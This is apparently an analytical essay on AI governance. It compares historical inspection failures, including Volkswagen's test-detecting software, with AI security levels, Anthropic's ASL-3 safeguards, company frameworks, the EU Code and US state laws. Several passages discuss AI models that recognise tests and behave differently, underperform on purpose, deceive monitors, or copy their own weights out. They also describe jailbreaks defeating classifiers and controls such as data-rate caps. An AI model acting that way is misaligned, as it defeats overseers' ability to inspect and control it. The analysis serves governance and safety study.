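People can drift into checking the wrong thing when nothing goes visibly wrong for a long time. British boilers exploded dozens of times a year, so it was hard to mistake a poor inspection for a good one. The Nimrod's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were a milder warning. They had not caused a disaster, so people came to see leaks as normal.

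The Nimrod does not show that safety cases fail in general. Haddon-Cave still calls them "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", giving crews and maintainers a major role in writing them, and having the armed services or their regulator draw them up instead of the manufacturers. A later British military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the method and includes a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that critics give the Nimrod too much weight, and that published data from North Sea oil and gas do not support the view that safety cases fail. But Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, like Buhl and colleagues, see little empirical evidence that safety cases help. People working on the Nimrod presumed it was safe, when the usual starting presumption is that a system is unsafe, and an auditor who checked only the paperwork would not have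 noticed.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

US law requires car makers to certify that their vehicles meet federal emission limits, and every vehicle sold must have a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The limits cover nitrogen oxides (NOx), which diesel engines produce and which harm health. The test takes place in a laboratory so that the agency can compare cars fairly and get repeatable results. This requires a fixed routine, which manufacturers need to know in advance so that they can design cars to pass.

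A fixed test routine is also easy to recognise. In a laboratory, a car follows a set pattern of speeds with its driven wheels turning on rollers, unlike almost any real journey. The engine's computer already receives much of the information needed to tell the two apart. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and turned the full emissions controls on only during it. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, gives a range of 10 to 40 times and puts the number of affected cars in the United States at nearly half a million. The first were from the 2009 model year.

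Inspectors who repeated the laboratory test would have kept getting a pass. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, examined emissions from the cars in use, and their results raised the questions that led regulators to the software. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. A week later, it told manufacturers that it was adding checks for such software to its own testing, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

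To catch this kind of cheating, a regulator has to make some tests unpredictable, which reduces the advance notice that fairness seems to require. It can manage this conflict by publishing the limit and keeping the details of some tests secret.

Volkswagen's software broke a specific rule against "defeat devices". Unusually, the rule covers how a product behaves when nobody is testing it, so it somewhat resembles a goal-based claim. Regulators could enforce it because people had written the software for a purpose, and Volkswagen admitted installing it. An AI model's behaviour comes from training, so there may be no such code to find and nobody who intended the behaviour.

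### The feedback condition

The three cases suggest that for checkable rules to come to track safety, failures must be frequent enough to expose a bad rule, visible enough for people to connect them with the rule, and survivable enough that people are still around to change it. The inspected object must also behave the same way whether or not it is being inspected. Boilers met all these conditions, yet nearly a century passed between the parliamentary committee's recommendations of 1817 and the ASME code. The Nimrod also behaved the same way under inspection, but the fatal failure was too rare for anyone to learn from it in time. Volkswagen's cars exceeded the emissions limit on almost every journey, but drivers could not see this, and the cars behaved differently under test.

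Three cases cannot establish a general law, and the North Sea may be an exception, since disasters on oil platforms are rare. Smaller failures, such as gas leaks, may happen often enough there to give the same warning. If so, people can learn even when disasters are rare, as long as they treat the smaller failures as evidence. The people responsible for the Nimrod did not learn from its fuel leaks.

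Present AI systems mostly meet the requirements about failure, because they make mistakes constantly, people notice many of them, and developers can repair the system or the rule afterwards. The exception is the catastrophic risks that frontier AI frameworks address. A framework could be badly wrong about those for years without an accident exposing it, as the Nimrod's safety case was. The requirement that the object does not respond to inspection holds for an access log or a locked door, but less reliably for AI models, some of which behave differently when they recognise a test.

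For a superhuman system, neither part of the condition is safe to assume. Its first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct the rule, and it might hide smaller failures that would have served as warnings. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the test, whereas a superhuman system could work out for itself when someone was inspecting it. It would have a reason to behave differently during an inspection only if it had aims that an honest inspection would thwart. So trusting an inspection of such a system's restraints already requires some confidence in its goals.

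## Security and deployment restrictions in company frameworks and the EU Code

Leading AI developers now publish rules for protecting their models' weights and limiting what users can do with the models. The European Union has put similar rules into a code of practice. The security rules are the most detailed, and they take some of their vocabulary from a 2024 report that graded security by the strength of the attacker it could withstand.

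### Grading security by the attacker

RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, interviewed about thirty experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), including national security officials and security staff at AI companies. The report covers only the theft or copying of weights. Once someone has stolen the weights, the developer can no longer monitor or restrict what they do with the model.

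RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. It then listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff and military takeover, and worked with the experts to score how feasible each was for each class. A security level is the protection that would stop the matching class of attacker. For each level, RAND drew up a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures the experts thought a company would need. A defence against an attack goes into the benchmark for the weakest class of attacker who could plausibly carry it out.

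| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
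| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except in commercial use, eight independent layers |

An auditor can check each measure in a benchmark, so two companies can compare their security on one scale. But RAND defines each level by an outcome, the failure of certain attackers, and the measures are only the experts' estimate of what that takes. The estimate is less certain at the higher levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels. About the last two, some thought that the SL3 measures would already stop anybody, and others thought that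 no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Both groups could therefore agree that a company had every SL5 measure in place and still disagree about whether its weights were safe. RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

The strongest attacker on the scale is a state, and the scale does not include a superhuman system. Extending it to cover one would be hard because RAND's 38 attacks are a sample of what human attackers have thought of. RAND included an attack if it found evidence that somebody had used it, if several experts testified that somebody had, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. RAND assumed that other attacks exist which security experts do not know about, and gave examples of states that had developed new methods years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

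At RAND's higher security levels, a company guards against unknown attacks by cutting the number of routes to the model weights until its staff can examine each remaining one by hand. It also adds independent layers of defence so that an unexpected failure in one does not expose the weights. This is probably the best reply that defenders of restraints have to the argument about unlisted routes.

 

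Designers can make two layers of safeguards independent only as far as they understand how each could fail, and one employee with authority over both can make them fail together.

RAND said of the top level, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It did not think that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and companies sell access to their models over the internet. It expected that reaching SL5 would take help from national security agencies, and that some of the work could take years. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, a measure that stops a criminal gang today may not stop the same gang in a few years. The first revision of *SL5 Standard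 for AI Security* (2026) has begun to turn the level into requirements for AI data centres. The people behind both efforts presumably think that no one has reached SL5 yet.

A scale of this kind works best for something a company can count and lock up. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level scheme to the techniques and know-how behind better models, and lists 44 ways of stealing them. A regulator can ask a company for the location of every copy of its weights, but nobody can list all the insights that engineers remember and could give away in a short conversation.

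### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds and specifies the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

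Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did so much better than its predecessor on key tests that the company "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard. Anthropic kept the option of withdrawing the protections if further tests put the model below the threshold. It therefore treated doubt as a reason for more restraint, much as a safety case starts from the presumption that a system is unsafe. Anthropic also noted that as models get closer to a threshold, it takes longer to test whether they have crossed it, so companies will probably have to act on such doubt again.

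The deployment measures limit what users can get from the models. Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can get past that training with jailbreaks, prompts that "essentially persuade the model to disregard its default constraints". Under ASL-3, separate language models called Constitutional Classifiers scan prompts and answers as they appear and block a narrow class of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Slower monitors check conversations afterwards, and the company pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat the safeguards. Anthropic then generates variations on each new jailbreak and trains the classifiers to block them, which it expects to take days to weeks.

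Internal and outside testers attacked the classifiers before release and found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it fixed. It concluded that the classifiers make jailbreaks harder to find but that none is perfect. Anthropic had a technical reason to add the classifiers, since the model's trained tendency to refuse was not reliable enough by itself.

The security measures make model weights harder to steal. Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, mentions more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and a rule that staff devices run only approved programs. Another control caps the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If, for illustration, the weights filled two terabytes and the cap were one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to get them out, which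 would give the security team time to notice the unusual traffic.

Unlike most restraints, the cap does not depend on how the attacker got in. Anthropic hopes it will eventually make theft very difficult even for someone who has compromised much of the rest of the system, though in 2025 the company described the control as preliminary. RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and bound to get in the way of legitimate work. A cap would also slow down a model that was trying to copy itself out, but it would not stop a model from persuading staff to raise the limit or doing damage through ordinary answers to users.

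Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, or attacks by states except where they use known methods. This puts it somewhere near SL3 on RAND's scale, and perhaps below SL3 on insiders. A superhuman system trying to copy its own weights out of the company would be a more sophisticated insider than any employee, so ASL-3 offers no assurance against one, and Anthropic did not claim that it did.

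Anthropic adopted these measures before the AI Act's duties on the most capable models began to apply in August 2025, so enforcement by a regulator is very unlikely to have been the main cause. The danger of misuse explains the deployment measures well, and a company has a commercial reason to prevent the theft of a model that was expensive to train.

### Twelve company frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more have since joined them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed such policies in 2023. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the twelve frameworks published by then.

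| Element | Frameworks that include it |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When or how often to evaluate models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

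More companies promise security and deployment restrictions than set the capability thresholds that would determine when a model needs stronger ones. Cohere and NVIDIA, for example, have commitments on securing model weights but no capability thresholds. Promises that could set a company back most, such as halting development, are less common than those it might have made anyway, and they may also be less durable. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

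These numbers cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks and leave out companies that published none. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, names several companies that had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing one, including Mistral AI and Minimax. The twelve frameworks are also not independent, since companies read their competitors' policies and METR had set out the model for all of them.

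Only three of the twelve, Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, list misalignment or loss of control among the dangers they cover. The excerpts METR collected show how two of these three, and another company that left such dangers out of its main list, handled the problem of measuring them.

OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It puts a model's tendencies to underperform deliberately on safety tests and to undermine safeguards in a separate group for research. OpenAI says some subjects in that group "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured", while others are there because they do not cause harm directly. OpenAI comes close to saying that it left a danger out of its binding rules because it could not yet measure it, but the passage does not prove this, because OpenAI does not say which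 reason applies to which subject.

xAI did set a number. It uses a test called MASK, which compares what a model answers when someone asks neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. To release a model, xAI requires a dishonesty rate below one in two. A model that lied in 49 out of 100 such tests would pass. Outsiders could check this rule if they had the model and the test, and it concerns the model's own conduct, so checkability does not confine companies to rules about security. The rule also illustrates how little a checkable threshold can promise.

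Google DeepMind's framework addresses misalignment by assessing a model's abilities, which does not require establishing its aims. It sketches two illustrative levels of "instrumental reasoning". At the first, a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that without further safeguards the company cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. At the second, the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. The second level describes a system that ordinary monitoring would not contain, which is the situation the Friendly AI writers had in mind.

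### Two commitments in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely. These companies must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary. Following it helps a signatory show that it complies with the Act, but is not "conclusive evidence" that it does.

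Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations and contains a single measure. Signatories must take mitigations that are "appropriate", including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaking. The measure lists eight examples, joined by "and/or". They include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and giving vetted users access first. Another example is techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't describe what such a guarantee would look like.

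Commitment 6, on security, requires a signatory to name the attackers it intends to stop, including outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and have no prior access to the company. An appendix sets 25 security objectives and lists at least one way of achieving each. Signatories must encrypt stored weights with "at least 256-bit security" as appropriate, keep an internal register of every device and location that holds them, and review who has access at least every six months. If a company departs from a listed measure, it must achieve the same objective in another way and justify the choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. It must also explain how far its security follows relevant standards or guidance,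 and the Code gives RAND's report as an example.

Under the security commitment, a company must follow the list or explain why it hasn't, while the list under the safety commitment is only a set of suggestions. An inspector could check in an afternoon whether the register of weights exists. To show that a company's mitigations were not "appropriate", the inspector would need an expert witness, and the company would hire its own expert to dispute the claim.

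This is what one would expect if drafters wrote precise rules where outsiders could check them. But cybersecurity is also an older field, with decades of standards to copy. The Code's recitals describe the search for the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and a drafter who did not know which method worked would write a vague rule even without considering whether outsiders could check compliance. Coglianese and Lazer's account of management-based regulation predicts the same text.

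The Code's rules on testing models help a little to separate these explanations. Methods for testing models are about as immature as methods for making them safe, yet the Code is fairly precise about testing, so the field's maturity cannot explain this precision. Under the Code, evaluators should have a doctorate, equivalent experience or a record of relevant work, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. An official can count days and samples and read a CV, but none of these shows that the evaluation reached the right answer. However, drafters who did not know which result to demand would also regulate procedure, so Coglianese and Lazer's explanation remains possible.

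### Loss of control, insiders and outside evaluators

Other parts of the Code fit the thesis less well because they treat a model's own behaviour as a source of danger, in addition to theft and misuse. Every signatory must assess four specified risks, which are weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and its possible sources include misalignment with human intent or values, deception and power-seeking. An appendix on the sources of risk also lists model propensities, or tendencies, including harmful resistance to having its goals changed.

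The EU Code also treats ability and aim differently when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and these tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities". A company can therefore satisfy this rule for loss of control by measuring ability alone, much as Google DeepMind does. Elsewhere, the Code mostly requires companies to describe a model's goals. They must report on its propensities and supply a specification of the principles they intend it to follow. An official can read the specification, but it records what the company intended, and the model may have learned something else.

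Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues define deception to include a model noticing an evaluation and underperforming on purpose, and evaluators must use up-to-date techniques to reduce that risk. If training on examples of bad behaviour makes later bad behaviour harder to spot, the company must say so in its report. It must also tell the AI Office about changes that could affect whether mitigations work, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder to read.

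The Code also treats AI models as possible insiders. Its definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. If that happens, the company must report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement. These restraints on the model itself suggest that the drafters cared about more than the immediate dangers of theft and misuse. But the protections are thin. The appendix sets four objectives for insider threats, and two of them, background checks and staff training, concern people. The other two require the company to check training data for signs of tampering and to run models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments such as virtual machines. A sandbox is easy to inspect, but the Code sets no particular standard for how strong it must be.

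The rules on outside evaluators are the clearest evidence against the thesis. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model itself, including its propensities where relevant to the risk. The exceptions are when the model is similar to or safer than one already evaluated this way, or when the company searched early and found nobody qualified. As appropriate, the evaluators get access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, which might help them detect skilful deception by the model. After release, the company must give further independent evaluators free access. It may not retaliate against them for their findings if they follow its disclosure rules, and in most cases it cannot delay publication of those findings for more than 30 business days.

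The Code's requirement for outside review is weaker for security than for models. The security objective applies "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the reviews should take place "as appropriate". Security is easier for outsiders to check, so ease of checking cannot have been the drafters' only consideration. They may have asked for less outside review of security because companies already had competent security staff and established ways of checking their work, whereas a company's own tests of its model are harder to trust. Security details are also sensitive, and each additional reviewer is another person who knows them.

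The evaluators have no power to fail a model. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them, and reports its reasons to the AI Office. It must also explain whether and how the evaluators' findings affected its decision.

### What follows from a failure

The five questions for telling the explanations apart have different answers for the company frameworks and the Code. The Code gives checkers more to examine, because signatories must hand over samples from their tests along with the written argument that the risk is acceptable. With a framework alone, an outsider can usually check only the text. METR found some commitment to oversight in all twelve frameworks, but the overseer can be the company's own board. The Code adds independent evaluators and the AI Office, which receives the company's framework and model reports unredacted, except where national security law requires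 redactions in the reports.

Company frameworks and the EU Code differ most in their sanctions. A company can usually rewrite its own framework, although some American states now require frameworks by law. The European Commission has had powers to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for false or misleading answers to a demand for information.

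Security practices suit such a demand because the Commission can ask for the register of weights and the record of access reviews and see whether any entries are missing. If it asked whether a model would resist being shut down, experts would dispute the answer. The Commission's power to evaluate models directly is more important to the thesis, because the Commission could use it to test tendencies as well as abilities. If it does, and fines a company over what it finds, goal-based claims will have proved more enforceable than Yudkowsky expected in 2001.

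The institutions' stated reasons mostly concern uncertainty. Anthropic said it could not rule out a capability and wanted to practise with the safeguards before it needed them. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. Its recitals do not explain why the security rules are so much more detailed than the safety rules, so OpenAI's remark about measurement is the most direct statement in favour of the checkability thesis.

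For systems stronger than their overseers, these documents offer plans for reassessment but very little evidence. RAND's scale goes no higher than attacks by states, and Anthropic tested its classifiers against human attackers. The Code requires companies to estimate when they will reach the next tier of risk, to leave a safety margin in case a model or a user gets round the mitigations, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for safety would no longer hold. They must generally update the report every six months for their most capable models on the market. These rules seem to reflect a belief that restraints work on present systems but might stop working later. A company whose model reached Google DeepMind's second level would have to tell the AI Office why the risk was still acceptable, and could no longer cite ordinary monitoring as the reason.

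## US laws, from California's vetoed bill to Illinois's annual audits

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, so the binding American rules come from the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill forbidding the release of dangerously unsafe models, but the governor vetoed it. A year later legislators settled for requiring developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. In 2026 Illinois added a yearly audit of whether developers follow their plans.

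### The duties in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against unauthorised access and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. The developer would also have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every modified version under its control.

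The shutdown rule restrained the model itself, and an auditor could have checked it easily by asking for a drill and timing it. But a drill only shows that the switch works on a model that does nothing to prevent the shutdown. The rule also covered only copies under the developer's control, not copies that someone had stolen or that the model had made elsewhere.

Two other duties concerned results. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling it. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little supervision, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime. A developer could have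 defended a release by arguing that its safeguards were strong or that its model had harmless aims, and a court would have had to decide whether the remaining risk was reasonable.

California's vetoed bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol with objective requirements, detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Developers would also have had to record their safety tests so that others could repeat them. From 2026, they would have had to hire an independent auditor each year to examine their compliance with all these duties, including the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

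California's vetoed bill would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement to the state's attorney general. The statement would have had to assess the risk that following the developer's safety protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm. Few safety rules require companies to assess this risk in writing.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's safeguards and policies mostly amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. This describes the protocol fairly but leaves out the shutdown rule and the ban on release.

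### Newsom's objection to the threshold

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to regulating models by the cost and amount of computing used to develop them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

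Newsom did not criticise the shutdown rule or the audit. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and wrote that the consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable", but he did not claim that a court would be unable to apply the bill. His veto message is therefore not direct evidence that regulators favour safety claims they can check. His complaint was closer to the opposite, that legislators had chosen a threshold that was easy to measure but did not match the danger.

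A compute threshold is attractive because it is easy to check. A developer can work out the number of operations from how many chips it used, how fast they are and how long they ran. SB 1047 defined a large computing cluster as one that could theoretically perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run below their theoretical speed, so training would take longer. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates could make a similar estimate without judging the model.

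SB 53, which California passed a year later, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the one based on training cost. It instead put its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, a figure that appears in a company's accounts. Newsom's point about small, dangerous models applies to this law too. The legislators partly conceded it, writing in the findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need more legislation.

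SB 53 also gives criteria for revising its definitions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, the state's Department of Technology must consider how simple a definition is to apply and whether developers could know before training that the law would cover them. It must also aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". This preference for what outsiders can check concerns whom the law regulates, and the same criterion does not appear in the duties themselves.

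Counting training operations also lets developers know before they build a model whether the law will apply to it, which a test of the model's dangerous abilities cannot do. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommended a way to change both the measure and the cutoff. They wrote the report for a working group that Newsom had requested in the month of his veto.

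### From safety duties to documents

The working group took no position on any particular bill. It summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and mostly recommended transparency, because AI companies disclosed little about their data, their safety practices or the effects of their models. But developers cannot disclose risks they have not understood, so the group also called outside assessment essential. Thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, they notice things a company's staff would miss, and they have no commercial ties to the developer.

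Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year. The developer must also report on each new model and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it does not ban unreasonably risky releases.

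| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | – | – |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | – | – |
| Published safety plan that the developer must follow | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Plan specific enough for a third party to check | Required | – | – |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2026 | – | From 2028 |
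| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the training compute, if the violation caused harm or an imminent danger | $1 million | $1 million |

Legislators dropped the shutdown rule, though it was a restraint they could check, and kept a requirement for documents. A simple preference for checkable restraints therefore doesn't explain their choice. A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its security for unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company might get round oversight. The law does not require any particular safeguard. A developer could list training its model to be honest as a safeguard, alongside access rules, and the state could fine it for not doing that training. In that sense the law is neutral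 between goal-based and restraint-based claims, and the state can enforce whatever the developer chose to state precisely.

The checkability thesis has more trouble explaining why legislators weakened verification. The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislators copied that sentence into the findings of SB 53 almost word for word, but left out third-party evaluations. They also dropped SB 1047's requirement for a protocol that a third party could readily check. Outsiders can see whether a framework exists and covers the ten topics, but will often struggle to find out whether the company follows it unless an employee tells them. Meyer and Rowan would expect a law like this, which produces respectable documents and few inspections.

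A better explanation is that legislators meet less resistance when they require what companies already do than when they impose new duties. The working group noted that companies already produce much of the information for internal use, so publishing it adds little burden. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and present the law as a way to make reporting consistent.

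Free-speech law also favours plain facts. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things. The working group reported that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not "highly subjective". A state can therefore more safely make a developer publish its security practices than its opinion of its model's goals. This favours claims that can be checked, to a degree, but the motive is to survive a lawsuit. It also explains only why legislators chose some disclosures over others. The First Amendment gave them no obvious reason to drop a shutdown switch, which is not speech.

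Legislators may also have wanted to learn more before setting substantive rules. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee quoted a warning that measures adopted on thin evidence might be useless, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if AI abilities jumped suddenly. Making companies report what they do produces evidence with little burden. It would be a good first step if the reports recorded failures and not only intentions.

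SB 53 does address a model's own conduct in its rules on incidents. A developer must report a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The duty applies only once the developer has noticed the deception, so a model skilled enough to avoid detection would go unreported. The state also may not hear about the most likely early evidence, because the rule excludes results from those tests.

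### New York, then Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came next. The state has since amended it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard, under the name "reverse federalism". Its support suggests that it finds the rules acceptable, but doesn't prove that they are weak.

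Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state House passed it 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5. The Daily Herald quoted its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, telling reporters that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards "so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe". MeriTalk SLG reports that the governor's office described the new requirement as independent "safety audits", but the enacted text is narrower.

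The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its thresholds and the ten topics of the framework almost unchanged from California. From 2028, a large developer must have a framework and review it every year. It can change or even weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. These summaries must be machine-readable, to make claims about models easier to verify. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

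The good-faith exception limits the state's power to punish false claims about a model's goals. Suppose a developer states that its model would never try to escape, and the model later does. The state could not punish the developer for the statement if the developer had believed it on reasonable evidence. As with the mine manager in Hart's example, a penalty for lying can only make people disclose what they know.

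Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their "compliance with the requirements of this Section". California's SB 1047 used almost the same words about its own audit, but that bill's section included the ban on risky releases and the duty of reasonable care. Illinois legislators revived California's audit but applied it to a smaller set of duties, which cover frameworks, reports and truthful statements.

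The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit as a move from relying on companies' own accounts to independent verification. This is correct, but the auditor verifies only that the company did what the section requires, and most of the section concerns what the company wrote and whether it acted accordingly.

Illinois requires auditors to have shown that they are competent and to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Its rules also protect their independence fairly well. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to report favourably. The Illinois act contains no penalty for auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state fine those who deliberately or recklessly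 broke its audit rules.

An auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents that the company published with redactions. To protect trade secrets or public safety, the company can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The access clause does not mention the model, so an auditor who wanted to run its own tests would have to argue that the model counts as material necessary for checking compliance, and the company could reply that its test records were enough.

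The audit report has to cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority;
- the methods used, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

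The assessment of internal controls goes furthest beyond reviewing documents. An auditor could find, for instance, that the person who approves a model's release reports to the person who sells it. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards but does not name any, and it does not specify the level of assurance, or how much evidence an auditor needs before signing.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can ask for access to the report, but the company may leave its redactions in place. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full version on request. Illinois therefore gives an auditor the company selects a fuller view of its safety work than it gives the attorney general, who can sue. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by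 the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to hold some.

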